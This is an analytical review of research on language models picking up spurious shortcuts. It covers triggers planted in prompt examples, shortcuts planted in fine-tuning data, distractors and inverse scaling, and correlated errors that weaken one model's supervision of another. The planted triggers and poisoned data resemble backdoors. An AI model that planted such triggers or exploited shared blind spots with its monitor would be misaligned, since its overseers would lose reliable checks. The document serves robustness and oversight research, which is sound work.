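In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted shortcuts in prompts for models to acquire. They chose a target label and added a trigger to the end of every prompt example with that label. They then added the same trigger to test texts with a different label. A model that followed the trigger would wrongly give the target label, while one that ignored it would do as well as it did without the trigger.

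Most prompts had four examples. The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." The team tested two sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of OPT, an open family of language models, on two sets of film reviews, one of product reviews and one of social media posts that might be offensive.

On one set of film reviews, the larger GPT-2 scored 63.5% without the trigger word and 22.0% with it, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The smaller GPT-2 lost less than a point, but this doesn't show robustness, because its accuracy without the trigger was only 50.8%, about the same as guessing. On the product reviews, the trigger sentence cut the smaller model's accuracy from 52.4% to 9.9%, so it too could follow some triggers.

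Two controls suggest that the models had learned a link between trigger and label. Adding triggers only to the prompt changed accuracy by less than 5 points in all but one case, and adding them only to the test texts changed it by less than 4 points.

The OPT models allow a better comparison of sizes, because all four could do the tasks. These are averages over the four datasets.

| Model | Accuracy without trigger | Drop with trigger word | Drop with trigger sentence |
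|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 29.6 points |
| OPT 2.7B | 82.7% | 5.4 points | 30.9 points |
| OPT 6.7B | 86.8% | 9.4 points | 29.5 points |
| OPT 13B | 90.0% | 18.9 points | 32.9 points |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on the trigger. For the trigger word, that conclusion depends almost entirely on the 13-billion-parameter model, since the other three show no clear trend. For the trigger sentence, size made little difference. The largest model lost slightly more accuracy than the smallest but still classified more of the misleading texts correctly (57.1% against 54.5%), because it was better at the task to begin with.

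In a second task, by contrast, the shortcut mostly hurt larger OPT models less, although Tang and colleagues describe the result as another case of larger models doing worse. The models had to find the director's name in a question about films. A marker such as "##" surrounded the director's name in the prompt's examples but an actor's name in the test questions. With a word as the marker, performance dropped by 15.6 points for the smallest OPT model and 6.6 for the largest. The largest also lost less than the smallest with the other marker, and with both markers on a second dataset about flights.

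Very few examples were enough to establish the shortcut. In a prompt with eight examples, a trigger in one of them caused a larger drop than a trigger in all four examples with the target label. Adding examples reduced the drop, even though the new ones also contained the trigger. The drop was largest with two examples for three of the OPT models and with four for the 13-billion-parameter model.

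### Hindsight Neglect

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. Eleven of the 99 entries won prizes. The paper measures scale by the amount of computation used in training, which depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of text, so its results do not isolate the effect of parameters.

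Two winning tasks used prompts with correctly labelled but misleading examples. In one, Hindsight Neglect, the model must say whether someone was right to accept a bet, which depends on the bet's expected value (the sum of each possible gain or loss multiplied by its probability). In all ten solved examples in the prompt, the person won if the expected value was positive and lost if it was negative, but the test question breaks this pattern.

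| Bet | Expected value | Outcome | Right decision? | Answer based on outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example: 91% chance of losing $900, 9% chance of winning $5 | −$818.55 | Lost $900 | No | No |
| Example: 30% chance of losing $5, 70% chance of winning $250 | +$173.50 | Won $250 | Yes | Yes |
| Test: 94% chance of losing $50, 6% chance of winning $5 | −$46.70 | Won $5 | No | Yes |

The smallest models scored about 50%, the same as guessing. Accuracy fell below 50% for models trained with roughly $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations or more. McKenzie and colleagues argue that the small models could use neither the outcome nor the expected value, while the larger ones could use only the outcome.

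To see how this produces falling accuracy, suppose a model answers by the outcome on a share $q$ of the test questions, by the expected value on a share $r$, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is

$$r + \frac{1-q-r}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{r-q}{2}$$

A small model with $q = r = 0$ scores 50%. A medium-sized model with $q = 0.6$ and $r = 0$ scores 20%, although it has learned more from the examples than the small one. A large model that always calculates the expected value scores 100%.

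The trend reversed at still larger sizes. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again for GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% for GPT-4. Accuracy also fell and then recovered strongly in Google's PaLM models. In the Anthropic and DeepMind families, it kept falling up to the largest sizes tested, which were smaller than the largest PaLM. More examples in the prompt raised accuracy at every size of the Anthropic model, but its larger versions still did worse than its smaller ones.

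Both rules fit all ten of GPT-4's examples, so it could succeed by preferring the expected value, without overriding the examples. The smaller models' preference for outcomes may come partly from pretraining, because people often judge a decision by how it turned out and the models had presumably read many such judgements.

On the other task, Repetitive Algebra, high scores from small models may be misleading. The prompt contains nine simple equations with the same answer, such as 39, then one with a different answer, such as 35. The answer to the test question is 39 again. A model that copies the most common answer gets this right without doing any algebra, and one that copies the most recent answer gets it wrong. Accuracy fell with scale in the GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic families, rose in PaLM, and was nearly perfect for GPT-4. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the smaller models may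 have been copying 39. If so, the decline was a switch from one shortcut to another.

They also discuss an earlier result for Codex, a model trained to write computer code. When the prompt contained code with subtle bugs, larger versions wrote more correct code than smaller ones, but their results fell further below what they achieved with clean prompts.

The largest models did not recover on every task. On a task that hid a new instruction inside text the model was supposed to copy, performance first improved with scale and then got worse. Trends seen in small models can therefore reverse in either direction as models get larger.

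### Planted shortcuts in fine-tuned Llama models

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted shortcuts in training data instead of in prompts. They fine-tuned BERT, two sizes of Llama 2 and one Llama 3 model to predict Yelp star ratings, emotions in online comments, and ratings of how a beer feels in the mouth.

The simplest shortcut was the word "honestly", inserted into none of the one-star Yelp reviews, 25% of the two-star reviews, and so on up to 100% of the five-star reviews. One test set kept this pattern, and another reversed it. Other versions used any of 15 similar phrases, or a sentence naming a country or a city as the place where the author wrote the review. For the subtler style shortcuts, a language model rewrote texts in formal or casual English, or in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. For the beer reviews, the shortcut was either the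 presence of comments about aroma or an aroma rating that matched the rating to be predicted.

The table shows how many points each model's macro F1 score fell between the two test sets. Macro F1, given here on a scale from 0 to 100, combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results across labels.

| Data and shortcut | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
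| Yelp, "honestly" | 31.0 | 4.2 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| Yelp, similar phrases | 20.3 | 5.9 | 14.2 | 1.0 |
| Yelp, country or city | 33.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| Yelp, formal or casual | 21.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 25.1 |
| Yelp, author's style | 33.4 | 5.4 | 13.4 | 8.4 |
| Emotions, "honestly" | 48.1 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 22.9 |
| Emotions, similar phrases | 33.7 | 8.4 | 2.3 | 19.1 |
| Emotions, country or city | 42.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
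| Emotions, formal or casual | 49.1 | 35.9 | 35.6 | 31.5 |
| Emotions, author's style | 45.1 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 36.7 |
| Beer, comments on aroma | 12.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Beer, matching aroma rating | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |

The Llama models usually lost less than BERT, a far smaller model pretrained on much less text. But the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost more than the 7-billion-parameter version in eight of the twelve tests, and about the same in another. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a larger model is not reliably more robust. They also suggest that better pretraining may make a model more susceptible to subtle shortcuts by helping it detect subtle features. Llama 3's large drop with matching aroma ratings fits this idea, but its small drops with the similar phrases and the city names on Yelp do not.

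The exact order of the two Llama 2 models is weak evidence about the effect of size. In four of the five Yelp tests, the larger model also scored lower when the shortcut still worked, so its fine-tuning may simply have gone less well. In the other, the "honestly" test, the larger model scored 72.3 against the smaller one's 51.4 with the usual pattern, and 16.1 against 47.2 with the pattern reversed. It had evidently learned the planted pattern much more thoroughly in that test. The style results are also uncertain, because rewriting a text can change the emotion or rating it expresses.

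Weakening the link between the shortcut and the label in the training data reduced the drops. Like BERT-era models, large models therefore benefit from examples that contradict a shortcut.

### Cues and distractors in newer models

Most newer tests examine misleading hints or irrelevant text instead of a shortcut that the model must learn from examples. One exception, described in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), resembles the design of Tang and colleagues. A black square marks the correct option in every solved multiple-choice question in the prompt, but a wrong option in the test question. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that on this kind of test, Gemma and Llama models often answered all the example questions again before reaching the test question. A program that read only the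 first line of the response would therefore have scored an answer to an example question.

Whether a model follows a hint can depend heavily on the wording. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on arithmetic problems with a suggested answer. With one wording, the model adopted all 12 wrong suggestions, in one case after working out the correct value. With another, it explicitly rejected all four. The samples are tiny, and the researchers chose the comparison after seeing the results, so the results show only that a capable recent model can still follow a wrong cue on a problem it can solve.

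In a much larger test, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026, *Lost in the Noise*) added irrelevant material to questions from 11 datasets covering document search, reasoning, tool use, and safety-related behaviour, including social bias. The material was a random document, a random chat history, or a "hard negative", which is a passage written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Two pairs of models allow a rough comparison by size.

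| Model | Score without distractors | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | −7.6% | −19.3% | −35.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | −9.0% | −19.6% | −38.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.4 | −22.6% | −20.4% | −43.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 58.8 | −15.2% | −16.1% | −40.5% |

The stronger Gemini model lost a slightly larger share of its score than the weaker one, while the larger Qwen model lost a smaller share than the smaller one. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because Google does not publish the sizes of its Gemini models and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each word.

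Lee and colleagues report drops of up to 80%, but this figure depends on their use of the harmonic mean, which falls sharply if a single score approaches zero. The model with the 80% drop, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.8% on one of the tool tasks with hard negatives. The ordinary mean of its 11 scores fell by about 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, wrote sets of four physics problems that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. The detail noticeably lowered Qwen2.5-7B's confidence in the correct answer in 50.0% of the sets, compared with 22.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, even though the two models are similar in size.

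In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.2, descriptions of two animal communities. One had 18 good and 8 bad actions, and the other had 9 good and 4 bad, so the proportions were the same. Most models chose a teammate from the larger community more often than people did. The researchers interpret this as the models seeing a link that the evidence does not support. But a cautious chooser might also prefer the community they have more information about, so the choice is not clearly an error.

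Longer reasoning does not reliably protect a model from distractors. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. In one question, the model had to say how many fruits it had when given an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest. DeepSeek-R1 determined the length of its own responses in that comparison, so confusion may have caused the long reasoning rather than the reverse. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

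In a task closer to a spurious correlation, the models predicted students' grades from habits such as study, sleep and stress. Study hours correlated most strongly with the real grades, at 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer without examples, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. With 16 solved examples in the prompt, its predictions stayed closely tied to study at every length of reasoning, so the examples corrected a shortcut that came from the model rather than the prompt. With longer reasoning and no examples, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini became less accurate, as Opus 4 did. Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 showed no clear trend, and Qwen3-32B improved.

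Gema and colleagues also tested models on the tasks from the 2023 contest and found that performance declined little as the models reasoned for longer. More reasoning and more parameters therefore seem to cause different failures, so results about the effects of one are poor evidence about the effects of the other.

*Spurious Prompts* (2026) gives a more direct hint that size can increase susceptibility. It used an automated search to find prompts that seem irrelevant but steer a model's answers, for example towards even numbers. The effect appeared to grow with capacity in the Qwen family. But prompts optimised to steer a model differ from accidental patterns in ordinary examples.

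None of these studies compares frontier models that differ only in size, and a search of work published up to October 2026 found no such comparison. The studies show that misleading cues still affect recent models, but not whether size makes the largest ones more or less susceptible.

### From prompt examples to a supervisor's labels

A student model trained by a weak supervisor also learns from examples with a consistent wrong pattern. But the prompt experiments differ from this case in how many examples the model sees, whether any examples contradict one of the rules, and whether training changes the model's parameters.

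The first two differences work together. Suppose a learner is choosing between a shortcut and the core rule, and treats each label as having a small probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. If the core rule disagrees with $m_c$ of the labels and the shortcut with $m_s$, then

$$\text{odds of the shortcut after} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m_c - m_s}$$

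In Hindsight Neglect, where GPT-4 succeeded, both rules fit every example, so $m_c = m_s = 0$ and the odds do not change, no matter how many such examples the prompt contains. The answer therefore depends on the model's prior preference between the rules.

If a supervisor labels the Waterbirds training set by background alone, the bird rule disagrees with 240 labels and the background rule with none. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, these labels multiply the odds of the background rule by $9^{240}$, which would outweigh any reasonable preference for the bird rule. A prompt with ten images chosen at random from this set would include none of those 240 about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$). A strong model might therefore classify by bird when it sees ten of these labels in a prompt, and by background after training on all of them.

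A less extreme supervisor can reverse the result. If it labels 60% of the 240 minority images correctly, the bird rule disagrees with 96 of those labels and the background rule with 144. The two rules give the same answer on the other images, so any labelling mistakes there count equally against both. The bird rule therefore fits the labels better, and more labels add to the evidence for it. However, a capable student may learn a third rule that fits better than either, such as using the background only when the bird is hard to see.

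Actual training does not carry out this calculation, and it may stop before the model has fitted the exceptions. The formula also assumes that the model considers both rules from the start, which is least realistic for small models reading a short prompt. With four examples, a small model may fail to detect the pattern, so a larger model that does detect it can look less robust. With thousands of examples and repeated parameter updates, even BERT learned every shortcut that Zhou and colleagues planted, usually more thoroughly than the Llama models did. For an obvious shortcut, larger models' advantage at detecting patterns probably matters much less in training than in a prompt.

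Strong models can still learn shortcuts during training, though. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems that contained a hidden hint. The model's reward rose quickly, but its performance broke down when the hint was missing or misleading. Larger models can also absorb more from their training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) planted various kinds of material in the pretraining data of language models with 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and found that the effects generally grew with size. For example, larger models benefited more from having seen benchmark questions in advance. None of the planted material was a shortcut that competed with a core feature, so this is only indirect evidence.

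The prompt experiments are probably most relevant to a student model when its supervisor's mistakes follow a subtle pattern. A weak student may be unable to represent the pattern and may learn the simpler, correct rule instead, while a stronger student may be able to copy the mistakes.

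## Shared training data and shared mistakes

A student model that still uses shortcuts can avoid its supervisor's errors if the two models use different shortcuts. Few researchers have tested whether two models use the same shortcut, but many more have measured how often two models, usually language models, make the same mistakes.

Two models have correlated errors if they give the same wrong answers more often than independent models of equal accuracy would. They have shared spurious reliance if both use the same shortcut. Shared reliance tends to produce correlated errors, but so do mistakes in the answer key.

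Models can be expected to share some mistakes. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes three situations where this can happen: the models learned from the same dataset, they use overlapping features, or they were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. A weak supervisor and a strong student that both learned from web text at least partly fit the first.

### How often independent models agree

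Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so raw agreement reveals little about their mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which compares the observed overlap with the overlap expected by chance. Let $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ be the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. If the models have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ and err independently, the expected share is

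$$c_{\mathrm{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

and error consistency is the excess as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

$$k = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

Two models that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right would agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of questions by chance. If they agree on 90%, their error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44, and both are wrong on 5% of questions instead of the 1% expected by chance. For two models with 60% accuracy, chance agreement is 52%, so the same 90% agreement gives an error consistency of 0.79.

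On questions with more than two options, error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. It also ignores how confident the models were. Goel and colleagues therefore developed CAPA, or chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. For each question $x$ in a set $D$, let $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ be the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$. The observed agreement is the probability that they would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities:

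$$c^{p}_{\mathrm{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

For the chance level, write $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ for the average probability each model gives to the correct option, and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. If every question has $m$ options,

$$c^{p}_{\mathrm{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

CAPA combines the two in the same way as error consistency. The score is 0 when the models agree as often as independent models would, and positive when they agree more often.

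To see how the measures differ, suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each and are always certain of their answers. Both are right on 60, each is right on 10 that the other gets wrong, and both are wrong on 20. Error consistency is 0.52 regardless of which wrong options they chose. CAPA is 0.58 if they chose the same wrong option on all 20 questions and 0.17 if they chose different wrong options every time.

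Both measures assume that independent models make errors on random subsets of the questions. But questions differ in difficulty, and this alone can produce a high score. Suppose our two 90%-accurate models both answer the easiest 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and choose answers to the rest independently at random. Each scores 90%, they agree on 90% of the questions, and error consistency is again 0.44, even though the models have only the difficulty of the questions in common.

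### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure, which was how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 12.7% |
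| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

The chance levels differ because most Hugging Face questions have ten options and the HELM questions have four. All the model pairs on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of those on HELM agreed more often than chance.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to see which pairs agreed most. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement rate on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only leaderboard with that information, and models of similar size also agreed more. With these factors held fixed, more accurate models still agreed more often. On Hugging Face, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 5 points more than two average models did, and on HELM the difference was 13.5 points.

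Some models may be related in ways the regression could not include. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Independent training seems very unlikely to produce such close agreement, so models from different developers do not necessarily have different origins.

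### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They split 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were more similar among more accurate models in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and on most of the reasoning tasks in Big-Bench Hard. Error consistency also rose with accuracy, as did a version of CAPA that ignores probabilities. A measure of the distance between the models' probabilities showed no clear trend, but it does not adjust for accuracy.

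Similar mistakes make one model a worse check on another. One study used nine models as judges and found that they gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Student models also gained less from a supervisor model's labels when the two already made similar mistakes.

One of their preliminary checks on the cause was whether difficult questions explained the trend. Similarity stayed about the same across levels of difficulty, with a slight rise on the hardest questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not a major factor. But they defined a difficult question as one that few models answered correctly, so a question that most models get wrong because of a misleading cue would also count as difficult.

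The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further on example requests and responses. Goel and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned from similar instruction data. They also compared Falcon3 Mamba, which uses an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, with three similarly sized transformers from the Falcon, Llama and Mistral families. The CAPA scores were as follows.

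| Pair | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama transformer | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral transformer | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama transformer | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral transformer | 0.02 | 0.16 |

They conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and tuning. This conclusion fits the first column, where the two Falcon models are the most alike. It fits the second column less well, since the tuned Falcon transformer resembled Llama and Mistral more than it resembled its Mamba counterpart. The comparison includes only one Mamba model, which is too few to settle the question.

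The low scores before tuning are surprising if overlapping web data makes models err alike, but CAPA also depends on confidence. A model that always gives the correct option 50% probability and splits the rest evenly among the wrong options scores 0 against an exact copy of itself. Untuned models may therefore look less alike than tuned ones partly because they are less certain. The version of CAPA without probabilities shows that confidence does not explain the whole trend with accuracy.

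A supervisor and its student also differ greatly in ability, whereas Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy, so their trend is weak evidence about such pairs. The regression by Kim and colleagues gives a rough estimate for two models with different developers and architectures, one a standard deviation above average accuracy and the other a standard deviation below. It implies that they agree on about 38% of joint errors on Hugging Face and 58% on HELM. Both figures are slightly lower than for two average models and still well above chance, so a large difference in ability seems to reduce agreement only a little.

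### Forecasts and regression coefficients

Newer evidence comes from forecasting, where models give a probability instead of choosing among answer options. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Spiro describes the three models as effectively one forecaster with some noise.

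Some questions dated from as early as 2019, and Spiro warns that the models may have seen the outcomes in training. He flagged 27% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were right and almost certain about them. Removing these questions changed the mean correlation only from 0.77 to 0.78. This filter would miss a leak that reached only one or two of the models.

The correlations have a more serious problem. Every model's error on a question contains the same outcome, so errors correlate even if the forecasts do not. Imagine two forecasters who each pick a random number between 0 and 1, without reading the question. If half the questions resolve "yes", the outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast has a variance of 1/12. The correlation between their errors is

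$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/12} = 0.75$$

which is about what Spiro found. Real forecasts are better informed than this, so 0.75 is not the right baseline for them, but neither is zero. Spiro compares his results with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, a range from earlier research that may not have calculated errors in the same way. Calculating the correlation separately for "yes" and "no" questions would remove the problem.

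All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average. But a forecaster who stayed close to 50% would make the same error if most questions resolved "no".

The same difficulty affects a third dataset that Kim and colleagues used, in which 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions. The errors of a typical pair of models correlated at about 0.65, but each model's error was its rating minus the same human rating.

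Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, offer something that the other studies lack, an identified cause. They asked language models to guess the coefficients of a regression from the names of its variables. A coefficient measures how much the outcome changes with one variable while the others stay fixed. For two variables on a standard scale, with correlation $r$ and coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the association of the first variable with the outcome on its own is

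$$\beta_1 + r\,\beta_2$$

Suppose house prices depend on district income ($\beta_2 = 0.6$) but not on the number of rooms ($\beta_1 = 0$), and richer districts have houses with more rooms ($r = 0.5$). The number of rooms then has an association of 0.3 with price, though it has no effect on it. A model that gives the number of rooms a coefficient of 0.3 makes the same kind of mistake as a classifier that relies on a photograph's background.

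The models' guesses tended to follow these overall associations. On data about house prices in California, this tendency accounted for 97% of the squared error. When Zou and Liu removed it, the correlation between different models' errors fell from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78. Most of the shared error on this dataset therefore came from the models confusing association with effect. Rewording the prompt did not correct this.

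The sample is small. The study relied mainly on two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and compared them using three answers from each. Each correlation for California is based on only eight coefficients. Zou and Liu note that they did not test whether two frontier models share errors to the same extent.

On another dataset, Zou and Liu drew the true coefficients at random, so no model could have known them. Removing the overall associations made no difference, and the errors still correlated at 0.96 to 0.99. Zou and Liu regard this as a further shared bias, but at least some of the correlation is built into the calculation because, as with the forecasts, the models' errors on each coefficient contain the same true value. Two models that answered zero for every coefficient would have perfectly correlated errors.

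### From a shared mistake to a shared shortcut

To get from correlated errors to shared spurious reliance, we need four claims.

1. Models give the same wrong answers more often than chance.
2. The excess comes from the models and not from the questions or the answer key.
3. It comes from a rule that the models apply generally, and not from memorised answers or a common origin.
4. The rule uses a feature that is only spuriously correlated with the right answer.

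The leaderboard studies support the first claim well. The others face several rival explanations.

Errors in the answer key can produce both the high agreement and its rise with accuracy. When the key is wrong, models that give the true answer are all marked as making the same error, and more accurate models give the true answer more often. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of questions in a four-option test, and two models otherwise err independently. They would give the same answer on 37% of their recorded joint errors if their true accuracy is 60%, 48% if it is 75%, and 78% if it is 90%. With a perfect key, the figure would be 33% at all three accuracies. The 5% is an assumption, but both leaderboard studies scored models against the benchmarks' own keys, so wrong keys could explain some of their results.

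*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. The share of models choosing a question's most popular wrong answer was spread fairly evenly from 23%, about the level expected by chance, to 100%. Anyone looking for errors in the answer key could start with the questions on which all 37 models chose the same answer. But the even spread suggests that the models' agreement has no single cause.

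Some wrong options are also more tempting than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure and CAPA treat all wrong answers alike, although accurate models may prefer one that is nearly right. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) modelled the choices of 189 language models on 31,554 questions. Its statistical model allows for differences between the wrong options, and it predicted unseen answers more accurately than models that record only right and wrong. But a tempting option doesn't rule out a shared shortcut. The option may be tempting because it is half right, or because it contains a familiar phrase that many models have learned to associate with correct answers.

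The letter of an answer option can also affect which questions models get right. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 24 models the same 500 questions four times, moving the options to different letters each time. He looked for groups of questions that the models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what one general skill would explain. The strongest such pattern followed the letter of the correct answer rather than the question's content. It depended mostly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time in the original order.

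When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four positions, little structure remained. The rest seemed to come mainly from two pairs of near-duplicate models, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. His test detects only patterns that differ between models, so this result is not evidence against shortcuts they all share. A shortcut that misled all 24 models equally would be indistinguishable from ordinary question difficulty. The test also uses only whether answers are right, not which wrong option a model chose.

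Leaked test data is a weaker explanation for shared mistakes because it usually makes models right, though it could cause shared mistakes if the leaked answers were wrong. Training on each other's outputs is a more serious possibility, because a model that learns from another's answers may copy its individual errors. Partly for this reason, Goel and colleagues left out pairs from the same developer, and Kim and colleagues adjusted for developer and architecture. Neither step would account for models from two companies that both trained on a third model's answers.

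| Study | Wrong keys | Tempting options or difficulty | Leaked answers | Common origin or copied outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Not controlled | Not controlled | Not controlled | Partly, by developer and architecture |
| Goel and colleagues | Not controlled | Checks difficulty only | Not controlled | Partly, by leaving out pairs from one developer |
| Ali | Not controlled | Rotates options and models difficulty | Not controlled | Identifies near-duplicates |
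| Spiro | Uses resolved outcomes | No options, difficulty not controlled | Removes likely leaks | Not controlled |
| Zou and Liu | Exact in the random test | No options | Impossible in the random test | Not controlled |

Two other studies from 2026 show how hard it is to separate these causes. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that models from different companies shared confident errors more often than the overall frequency of those errors would predict. He lists shared bias, a memorised rule of thumb and a preference for certain option positions as reasons models might agree without being right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a different type of automatic judge when both graded work against a rubric. It lists shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters among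 the possible causes, and concludes that they cannot be distinguished with its data.

Even if the models share a general rule, it may not be a shortcut, since two models that both lack a fact may make the same sensible guess. Of these studies, only Zou and Liu's identifies a shared rule that resembles a spurious correlation, and the result is clear on only one dataset. It is therefore plausible that models rely on the same spurious correlations, but the evidence is mostly indirect and weaker than the high agreement rates suggest.

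### Changing the cue for both models

A better test would extend counterfactual sensitivity from one model to two. Researchers would change only the suspected cue in each example $x_i$ to make a copy $x_i'$, and count how often both models change their answers on the same examples:

$$J(f,g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i) \neq f(x_i')\right]\,\mathbf{1}\left[g(x_i) \neq g(x_i')\right]$$

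If the two models' changes were independent, $J$ would be close to the product of their sensitivities. Suppose swapping the background changes a supervisor's answer on 400 of 1,000 bird images and a student's on 150. With independent changes, both answers would change on about 60 images. If the researchers found 140, the supervisor would also be sensitive on nearly all the images where the student still is.

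The test also needs a control, because both models may change their predictions on the same blurry bird images however the background is changed. Replacing one forest with another would show how often this happens. If both models change their predictions on the same image more often when a lake replaces the forest, that would be evidence that both rely on the type of background.

The test compares each model with itself, so errors in the answer key cannot affect the result. Tempting options stay the same in both versions. If memorised answers were the cause, replacing a forest with another forest should disturb them about as much as replacing it with a lake. The test would not rule out copying, because one model may have learned the shortcut from another's outputs. Even then, the student would share its supervisor's shortcut, and the labels would reinforce it.

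Existing studies have carried out parts of this test. Ali rotated the answer options for 24 models, changing only one cue, the answer letter, and one model accounted for most of the effect. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) changed the content of logic problems so that they contradicted common sense. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 61.25% on one dataset, but there was no similar pattern on another. This method shows how to change a cue in text, but a result for one model cannot show whether others share the weakness.

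The SpuriVerse test by Yang and colleagues provides the closest evidence for images. Models from several companies scored low, which suggests that the test's cues misled more than one model. But Yang and colleagues reported each model's accuracy, not whether the models changed their answers on the same images. A brief search found no study that reports this overlap for an ordinary shortcut such as a background, though one may exist.

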